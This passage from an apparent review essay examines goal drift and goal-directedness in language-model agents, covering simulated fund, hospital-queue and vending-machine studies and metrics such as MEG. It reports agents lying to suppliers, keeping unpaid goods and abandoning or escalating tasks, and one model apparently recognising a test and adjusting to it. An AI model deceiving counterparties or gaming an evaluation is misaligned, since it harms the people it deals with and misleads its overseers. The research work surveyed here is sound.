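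Nearly all the wrong calls were to tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone. Of the 4-bit model's 1,646 wrong calls, all but three were to tools that the original model had also called by mistake.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to how close the model already was to an error. Suppose it gives the right tool a score of 5.1 and the wrong one 5.0, and rounding shifts the scores by up to 0.2. The wrong tool may then score higher, which would not happen if it had started at 2. This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the records did not include the scores.

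The repair prompt contained a list of the available tools and an instruction to diagnose each failed call and try again. With this prompt, wrong calls almost disappeared, so the model could still choose the right tool. It also recovered from failures as often as before, so it was still working towards the customer's goal. Compression seems to have made it less likely to follow one requirement of the task. But the error rate rose clearly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and in none at 8 bits.

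Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerDistill*, describe something closer to goal neglect. Their compressed agents overlooked requirements or conditions of a task. One created the files the task required but left some empty. The researchers returned an agent to the point just before such an error and gave it four more attempts. Without help, it found a correct action at 9.6% of these points. When the uncompressed model pointed out what it had overlooked, that rose to 82.3%.

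The help included a rule for correcting the error, and the uncompressed model revised it after each failed attempt, so some agents may have needed to learn what to do as well as remember what mattered. But the compressed agent still had to produce the action itself, so in most cases it retained that ability.

Cui and colleagues then trained compressed agents to make the same corrections without help. One model's average score on five tests was 53.5 before compression, 46.4 after ordinary 4-bit compression and 53.2 after the training. At 2 bits, ordinary compression cut the score to 18.9, and training raised it only to 43.0. Training recovered a smaller share of the loss at 2 bits, probably because severe compression destroys some capability.

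Compression can also change how an agent reaches a goal without much effect on how often it succeeds. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave coding agents contest problems and a tool for running their programs. One small model solved 27 problems in 345 attempts before compression and 25 after one type of 4-bit compression. It had solved 17 of the original 27 without running any code, but after compression it used the tool for all 25. A different model tried the tool less often after compression.

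Comparisons between compressed models may depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested how well two models recovered when a tool temporarily failed, using 20 tasks and five prompts. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery rate 35 percentage points higher than the 4-bit version. With another, its rate was 50 points lower. A developer who tried only one of these prompts could conclude that compression had badly damaged the model's ability to recover or greatly improved it.

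## Language-model agents that drift from their instructions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal that someone gave it. It can happen without anyone steering, compressing or removing parts of the agent's model. As a language-model agent works, its messages and the results of its actions build up into a long record, which the model rereads before each step. The model's weights stay the same, but the original instruction makes up a smaller and smaller part of what it reads.

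To measure goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every three simulated months, the agent received a budget and a list of stocks, and could look up information and buy or sell stocks. No single purchase could serve both goals.

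### Two kinds of pressure

In some runs, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that competitors were making more money, or that pension funds depended on its profits. None of the messages contained an instruction to change its goal. If the agent began pursuing the other goal, it received articles praising the fund's new direction.

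In other runs, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal as a means to its own. For example, an agent whose final goal was low emissions had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion, then switch to its final goal. Nobody told it when the fund had reached that size, so it had to keep checking. In some of these runs, the agent also received hostile messages.

Arike and colleagues scored each run against a baseline run without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift through action was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They also scored drift through inaction after a detour, which is the extra share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks compared with the baseline. In an invented example, an agent with 30% of its portfolio in the wrong stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline, would score 0.25. Both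 scores run from 0 to 1, and each model did 20 runs in each condition.

When the prompt only stated the goal of making profits, hostile messages produced action scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. All four models drifted significantly less when the prompt added that the stated goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the prompt, since a human fund manager whose only instruction was to make money might still listen to angry shareholders.

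The detour was harder for the agents, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its detour runs, some with detours of more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Agents often bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, even though the prompt told them to sell high-emission stocks after the detour.

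At the end of the runs that combined both kinds of pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. In these older models, agents' stated goals mostly matched their behavior.

### Copying the record

A long detour puts a lot of text between the instruction and the agent's next decision, and it fills the agent's context with examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift scores were much lower than after a real detour, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift.

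The researchers then kept the messages the agent had received during the detour but replaced all its replies with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would write gibberish, buy nothing and get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most after real detours tended to get the highest scores. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive". Because an agent that writes gibberish has not taken up the rival goal, the experiment is better evidence that copying can stop an agent from pursuing its goal than that copying makes it pursue a different one.

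In another test, closer to the original failure, each model continued a record that the other had written. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing GPT-4o mini's, bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini whichever record they continued. Drift seems to depend on both the record and the model.

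This resembles how practice turned rats' actions into habits, except that practice changed the rats' brains, while a record does not change a model's weights. If the record alone causes the drift, an agent restarted with only its instructions should pursue its goal again.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They also included GPT-4o mini for comparison. They ran each experiment ten times.

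Their drift score depends on what the fund owns at a given moment. If *R* is the money in the right stocks, *W* the money in the wrong ones and *T* the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*R* − *W*)/*T*

Suppose the fund has $100 million, with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones. Its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. If $20 million of the $80 million were in cash instead, the drift would be 0.3, because idle money counts as half wrong. An agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero drift. The earlier action score did not allow this because it added up every investment since the start.

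In the original test, with hostile messages for 30 steps, drift stayed at or very near zero in all the newer models. Only GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profits, and had it continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote about "our commitment to sustainability", although the system prompt still told it to ignore emissions. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original goal.

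All these takeovers started from the same record, so the ten runs can't show how often a drifted record has this effect. Most models also behaved very differently from one run to the next. But the results differ enough from the original test to matter to anyone who has several models work on one long task. A model that looks reliable when it starts a task may be much less reliable when it takes one over. Menon and colleagues advise developers to monitor what agents pass on.

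### Reversing the goal

Models may be more likely to follow a record they wrote themselves. To test this, Menon and colleagues let each model maximise profits for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt, without announcing the change, to call for minimal emissions. To the model, it would look as if it had spent nearly four years doing the opposite of its instructions.

The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking also did so in most runs, and in one of them it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, as did Qwen3-235B. In almost every run, the model followed one goal or the other completely.

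One possible explanation is that system prompts have little influence on some models. The researchers tested this by putting a user message that called for low emissions directly after a system prompt that called for profits.

| Model | Kept to the goal after takeover | Adopted the reversed goal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Yes | Always |
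| GPT-5-mini | Consistently | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Partly | Mostly | More than without thinking |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Third best, after the GPT models |

Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than the Gemini models when a user contradicted it, but worse when the model's own record contradicted it. A difference in one general ability to obey system prompts can't explain both results. The Gemini models may have treated the user's message as a legitimate update, which would be a decision about whom to obey rather than a failure to keep a goal in mind.

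### Knowing the goal and keeping the wrong stocks

Several models named the right goal and still scored badly. In one run, after completing a 32-step detour of its own, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and put its new money into the stock with the best forecast. It described two low-emission stocks as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

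Old holdings can account for most of the drift score. Suppose a model inherits 30 quarters of wrong investments and then invests correctly for ten quarters, with the same budget each quarter and constant prices. If it sells nothing, 75% of the fund is still in the wrong stocks, and its drift is 0.75. A reader could take a score that high to mean that the model has abandoned its goal, even though all its own purchases were correct.

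The same arithmetic affects comparisons between longer and shorter records. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini completed a detour of 16 or 32 steps and then ten more steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models drifted more after the longer detour, and Menon and colleagues suggest that the length of the record may influence drift. But if GPT-4o mini never switched goals, a successor that bought only the right stocks and sold nothing would score 26/36 (0.72) after the short detour and 42/52 (0.81) after the long one. The size of the inherited portfolio could therefore explain part of the difference.

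Menon and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to realise that they were supposed to sell. They compared two system prompts in the takeover experiment. Both told the agent to use its whole quarterly budget to maximise profits, and one added that its entire budget, including earlier investments it could sell, should go into the stocks with the highest growth. GPT-5-mini drifted without this addition and kept perfectly to the goal with it, so ambiguity probably explains its failure. Most of the others improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. The transcript in which Qwen3-235B declined to sell comes from a run with the more explicit prompt.

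Reluctance to undo earlier choices could explain why models made the correct purchases but not the sales, and why the older models kept polluting stocks they were instructed to sell. The reversal test is evidence against it as a general explanation. To pass, a model needed an average drift from its former goal of more than 0.8 over the last ten steps. With equal budgets, a model that only bought new stocks and never sold the old ones could have scored at most 10/25, or 0.4. The models that passed must therefore have sold most of their old holdings. They included both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed to recover fully after a takeover.

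The two tests differ in the trades they required as well as in who wrote the record. In the reversal test, models had to sell polluting stocks and buy green ones, and after the takeover they had to do the opposite. A model that prefers low emissions might find the first task easier. Menon and colleagues mention this possibility, suggesting that a model might interpret an unclear goal in line with its existing preferences. Running both tests in both directions would help show whether such a preference affected the results.

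Goal neglect is the remaining candidate explanation, but Qwen3-235B is not a clear example of it. The model stated the overall goal but denied having any instruction to sell, whereas the people in Duncan's letter task could state the rule they were breaking. A better test would ask the model, just before a trade, what it was instructed to do with old investments. If it answered correctly, kept the stocks anyway, and then sold them when someone told it to, its behavior would be much closer to goal neglect. For now, an unclear prompt explains one model's drift, and no single explanation accounts for the drift in the others.

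### Sorting a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues also built a simulation in which the agent had less to undo. The agent managed the queue in an emergency room and was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill each patient was. It came under pressure from reports of deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity. At each step, every critically ill patient had a 20% chance of dying.

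Here the drift score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent has made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the agent could put four pairs in the wrong order. If it places one uninsured patient first, then both insured patients, then the other uninsured patient, two of the four pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

Most of the newer models drifted little over 45 steps, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Each experiment had only five runs, but recovery was clearly easier than in the trading simulation.

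The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, that the runs may have differed in length, or that the values involved may influence models to different degrees. Another likely reason is that the patients in the queue kept changing, while bad investments stay in a fund until somebody sells them. Between one and four patients arrived at each step and up to four left, so a bad order soon disappeared even if the agent moved only the new arrivals.

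Whether drift is a failure here is also debatable. An agent that moves a dying patient to the front of the queue may have forgotten its instruction or may object to it, and it gets the same score either way.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending-machine business. Nobody pressured the agents to change their goal, but they broke down more dramatically than the fund managers did. Each agent started with $500 and a machine that cost $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent filled the machine on the first agent's instructions. Simulated customers bought less when prices were high and more on certain days. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

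None of these tasks is difficult on any single day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task for five hours. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The trouble usually began when an agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. If the goods arrived later that day, the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents concluded that something was badly wrong.

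In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as a financial crime. The program kept telling it to continue its mission, but it replied that "the business is dead", although it still had most of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for goods before they arrived, then accused the supplier of keeping its payment even though they had since been delivered. It threatened legal action every day and eventually gave the supplier one second to comply.

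These failures differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal to work would have been reasonable if the business really had closed, so it may have had a false belief about the world rather than a new goal. Haiku was still trying to get money but had stopped running the machine. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini used its tools correctly early on, but later it repeatedly wrote that it was moving to the next day without using the tool that would do so, rather like the patient who said "I must raise my hand!" but did not raise it. The model may have been copying its own mistake as examples of it built up in its record, but nobody tested this.

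Some breakdowns were temporary. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept the ability to run its business throughout one, although it declared that the business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At one point it wrote a plea for something else to do. It then used the date on an old email to infer that its delivery had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Why a full memory does not explain the breakdowns

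A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In most of these runs, the agent saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its record and could save notes elsewhere. An obvious explanation for the breakdowns is that the window filled up.

A full context window does not explain well when the agents stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window filled. Backlund and Petersson compared the two dates across nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167.

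That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, though. An agent that writes little each day will take more days to fill its window and may also take more days to reach whatever makes it fail.

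Changing the size of the context window is a better test of whether agents fail because old information drops out of view. If they do, a larger window should help. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a window of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. This suggests that a longer record can itself be a problem, which would fit the evidence of copying in the trading simulation. But the result comes from five runs of one small model at each size, and breakdowns also occurred with the smallest window.

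When the researchers removed the daily fee, and with it the pressure to earn money, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

### Newer agents over longer periods

The best current models do not typically break down this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, simulates a full year and typically takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The company reports that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the original simulation, tool use fell markedly after about 120 days.

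In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,514.70. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484.21, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because the rules and run length have changed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. An agent can evidently stay on task for the whole year and still earn far less than it could.

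An agent can also score low for reasons that have little to do with drift. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628.48. According to 新智元, the model recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. The model may have been pursuing profit badly, or partly trying to do what it thought the examiners wanted.

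Some recent agents have lied to make money without drifting from their instructions. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the system prompt said that only the final bank balance would count. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that holds firmly to a goal may also be harder to correct.

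*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, in Andon Labs' recent *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invented and ran 15 online businesses with real money, and all 15 made a loss. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

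| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

A loss after three days is not evidence of drift, since many new businesses lose money for much longer. The ranking is also a poor guide to goal-directedness, because an agent that did nothing and left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising.

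## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

A business may lose money because its manager pursues profit badly or pursues something else. To tell these cases apart, some researchers measure how well a goal predicts a system's actions, rather than how well the system performs.

The idea comes from philosophy. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional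 stance really has beliefs and desires.

Damage can make a stance fail to predict behaviour. Dennett's example is an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behaviour only physics can predict. Similarly, anyone who expected Luria's patient to follow the instruction he had just repeated would have wrongly predicted that he would raise his hand. If predictions from a goal become less accurate after an injury, the size of the drop is one measure of how far the goal has stopped guiding behaviour.

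### A score for a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves left or right.

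The first step is to work out what a mouse that wants cheese would do. A perfect one would always head for the cheese, but a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success, and for each level they choose the policy with the highest entropy, or unpredictability, because it requires the fewest extra assumptions. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. It might get it every time on the right and 60% of the time on the left, but wanting cheese gives no reason to expect that difference. The highest-entropy policy is to head for the cheese 80% of the time on both sides.

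The second step is to find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse. If the real mouse heads for the cheese with probability *p* and the model mouse does so with probability *q*, the model's average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

This is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse actually did, so a score closer to zero means a better prediction. It is highest when *q* equals *p*. Guessing at random scores ln ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two:

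MEG = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, that is −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19.

In longer tasks, the policies that assume the least choose each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βV*), where *V* measures the payoff expected after that action and *β* measures how reliably the system picks the better option. If *β* is zero, the system acts at random. In the mouse example, if cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a *β* of ln 2 gives the mouse a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going for the cheese, as before. An algorithm adjusts *β* until the model achieves the same payoff as the real system.

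### Damaging the mouse by degrees

Suppose an injury makes the mouse less and less likely to head for the cheese. The last column shows roughly how many trials an observer would need, on average, before the evidence favoured the best-fitting policy over chance by 20 to 1.

| Chance of heading for the cheese | MEG | MEG with a sign | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 9 |
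| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 16 |

The MEG score falls fastest when a reliable system first starts making mistakes. One mistake in ten trials removes almost half of the score, and a mouse that still heads for the cheese 60% of the time scores close to zero. MEG is therefore good at detecting early damage to a very reliable system but poor at distinguishing a weak goal from no goal.

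At 0.2 the score is back to 0.19, because a mouse that usually avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that usually approaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a variant that makes the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, though they use the unsigned version for simplicity. The signed version is better for detecting damage, because the unsigned score stays the same when a mouse goes from 0.8 to 0.2.

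Even the signed score doesn't show why the mouse goes the wrong way. It may have come to dislike cheese, or a surgeon may have crossed its nerves so that it turns left when it tries to turn right. The score also doesn't show where a partial failure occurs. The lopsided mouse, which always finds the cheese on the right but only 60% of the time on the left, gets 0.19, the same as the mouse that makes mistakes on both sides. A mouse that wants cheese as much as ever but can no longer see it clearly also gets 0.19, so some other measures correct for capability.

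Averaging can completely hide a change in behaviour. If a mouse heads for the cheese on 50 trials and avoids it on the next 50, it scores 0 over all 100 trials but 0.69 on each half scored separately. To follow the change, an observer has to divide the record into periods long enough to give a stable estimate and short enough not to mix two kinds of behaviour.

### A mouse that only turns left

Now suppose the injured mouse can only turn left. It still gets the cheese half the time, and it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. But it scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, as high as a healthy mouse scores for getting cheese. By this measure, the mouse is pursuing a goal perfectly, even though its injury prevents it from doing anything else.

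MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own actions. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little, and recommend scoring systems on the results of their actions rather than the actions themselves. That doesn't help in a world of three squares, where the mouse's position always matches the direction it turned. But in a larger maze, a mouse that wanted to be on the left would sometimes turn right to get round a wall, while one that could only turn left would walk in circles.

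*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that adding a goal explains nothing more when one mechanism already explains everything a system does, which is true of the stuck mouse. An animal looking for food, by contrast, does many different things in response to different sights and smells. No single mechanism explains all these actions, but describing the animal as seeking food brings them together.

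The choice of candidate goals matters just as much when the mouse is partly distracted. In the table below, the third mouse heads for the cheese on a random half of the trials and turns left on the others.

| | Scored for cheese | Scored for being on the left | Scored for valuing both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
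| Does each half of the time | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

A tester who considered only cheese would conclude that the third mouse had almost stopped pursuing anything. The mixed goal predicts the mouse's behaviour much better because it accounts for the trials on which the cheese is on the left, but the tester has to think of that goal first.

An investment agent that follows instructions to maximise profits on some days and cut emissions on others may look aimless to someone who scores it only on profits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such an agent's score has to take its instructions into account.

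When nobody knows the goal, a computer can search for the one that best fits the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with an agent on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent had to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes blew it upwards. They made a growing share of its moves random and scored its behaviour against both the official goal and the best-fitting goal a small neural network could find.

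| Random moves | Official goal | Best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the moves become more random, as they should. In a second experiment, an agent that always moved optimally towards a single goal square scored 37.8 for the official goal and about 34 for the best-fitting one. If the two experiments are comparable, making a tenth of the moves random removes more than 90% of the official goal's score but only about a quarter of the best-fitting goal's. This may be because the official goal penalises falling off the cliff so heavily that an agent pursuing it would almost never step towards the edge, so a few random steps count heavily against that goal.

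Using both scores could help diagnose a change. If both fall, the system has become harder to predict from any goal in the search. If only the official score falls, the system may have a new goal, or it may be stuck in a routine, like the mouse that turns left.

A score can also fall when nothing is wrong with the system. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, the official score halved to 18.9, although the agent still moved optimally. An easy goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. Longer tasks with more options allow higher scores, up to *n* ln *m* for *n* choices among *m* options, so it makes sense to compare scores before and after damage only on the same task. Even then, a small change can have a large effect, because one different move at the start may take a system into situations where it behaves completely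 differently.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, but a stuck mouse doesn't move at random. A better comparison would be with a simple rule such as "always turn left". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make that comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if its behaviour is easier to explain as a reaction to its input, and an agent if it is easier to explain by what the system is trying to achieve.

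Their test system moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, it chooses each move from what is in front of it and what it did last. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves each, and so about 280 trillion possible rules. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of error. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and use Bayes' rule, which updates the odds according to how well each explanation predicted the moves. Their results imply these odds:

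| Behaviour | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow walker is a useful case because an injured system may take a poor route to a goal it still has. The odds favour a goal-directed explanation even more strongly for the slow walker than for the direct walker, probably because the longer journey provides more evidence. The method classifies the system that walks in circles as a device, which is correct for a mouse that can only turn left.

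Whether a system counts as a device in this sense doesn't depend on how it works inside. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that picks a move by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing how the network reacts would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing its reactions is about as simple as describing its goal. Lhermitte's patients, who used whatever he put in front of them, might count as devices, since a list of objects and their uses would predict their actions better than the purpose of their visit.

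Orseau and colleagues also tested a system that set off for one balloon and then turned back for another. Assuming that an agent could have only one goal, the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. When they allowed the goal to change, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the odds favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. A monitor that assumes a fixed goal could therefore mistake a change of goal for the loss of all goals.

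The method needs only one record of what the system saw and did, plus a map of its world. It updates the probability of each goal at every step, so it is well suited to following a change as it happens. Its estimate lags behind the change, though, because different goals often lead to the same moves. In the example, the probability of the second balloon came close to 1 only once the system had passed the entrance to a corridor.

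The odds also look more certain than they are, because the only explanations considered are one set of reactive rules and the goal of reaching one of four balloons. A system that walked purposefully to an empty corner would fit neither explanation well. Orseau and colleagues say that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already believes.

### Comparing a policy with randomly drawn ones

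Xu and Rivera try to avoid naming candidate goals. They imagine three ways of drawing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second invents a random reward function and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The third does the same but with rewards in only a few places, which should favour policies that plan further ahead. A policy counts as goal-directed if the second or third method is more likely to produce it than a less goal-directed method is.

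A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, can estimate this ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of random and reward-seeking policies and gives one policy an 80% chance of being reward-seeking, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They found the best policy for half of them and used random policies for the rest. The most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy chose actions that left the system in the same state. Reward-seeking policies chose such actions less often and kept more future options open.

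A patient who sits on a bench all day would score low by that standard, which seems right, but so might someone who has reached a goal and has good reason to stay put. The score also doesn't identify the goal, so it might not change if a system swapped one goal for another and pursued the new one equally well.

Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematical problems, with feedback on one randomly chosen token of each text, on ten tokens or on all of them. A classifier trained on the activations of models from one set of problems could correctly rank models from another set by how many tokens had received feedback. This shows that different kinds of training leave recognisable traces in the activations. It is weak evidence about goals, because nobody showed that the model with feedback on a single token was any more goal-directed than the others.

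### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, whereas the methods so far observe what a system does. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

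0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.3. If someone then changes the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time, heading left gives the better chance, 0.7. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to heading left once it has learned about the change, but a mouse that can only turn one way will not. Outcome devaluation is a similar intervention, except that it changes how much the animal wants the outcome, not the effects of its actions.

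The test can also separate a final goal from a step towards it, which MEG can't always do. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, a system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A monitor can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in an agent's short-term behaviour. But a mouse that wants cheese can also look as if it only wants to stand on a certain square. To tell the difference, Kenton and colleagues would make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it wanted the square only for the cheese.

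A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have designed it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent together. They treat most trained neural networks the same way, since a network's policy usually stays fixed after training. Ashby's homeostat does better than a thermostat because it changes its own connections when someone reverses one. A language-model agent could pass with fixed weights if it read that the rules had changed and changed its behaviour to suit.

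This definition has been influential, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on it. But it is hard to use as a measure of damage. Researchers have to intervene, make sure the system can notice the change, and often wait for it to learn. An injury that slows learning could look like the loss of a goal, a doubt Manohar and Akam raised about the patients with the vending machines. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the proof that it works assumes agents that always choose optimally, so it does not measure gradual decline.

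| | What the tester needs | Could it follow a change? |
|---|---|---|
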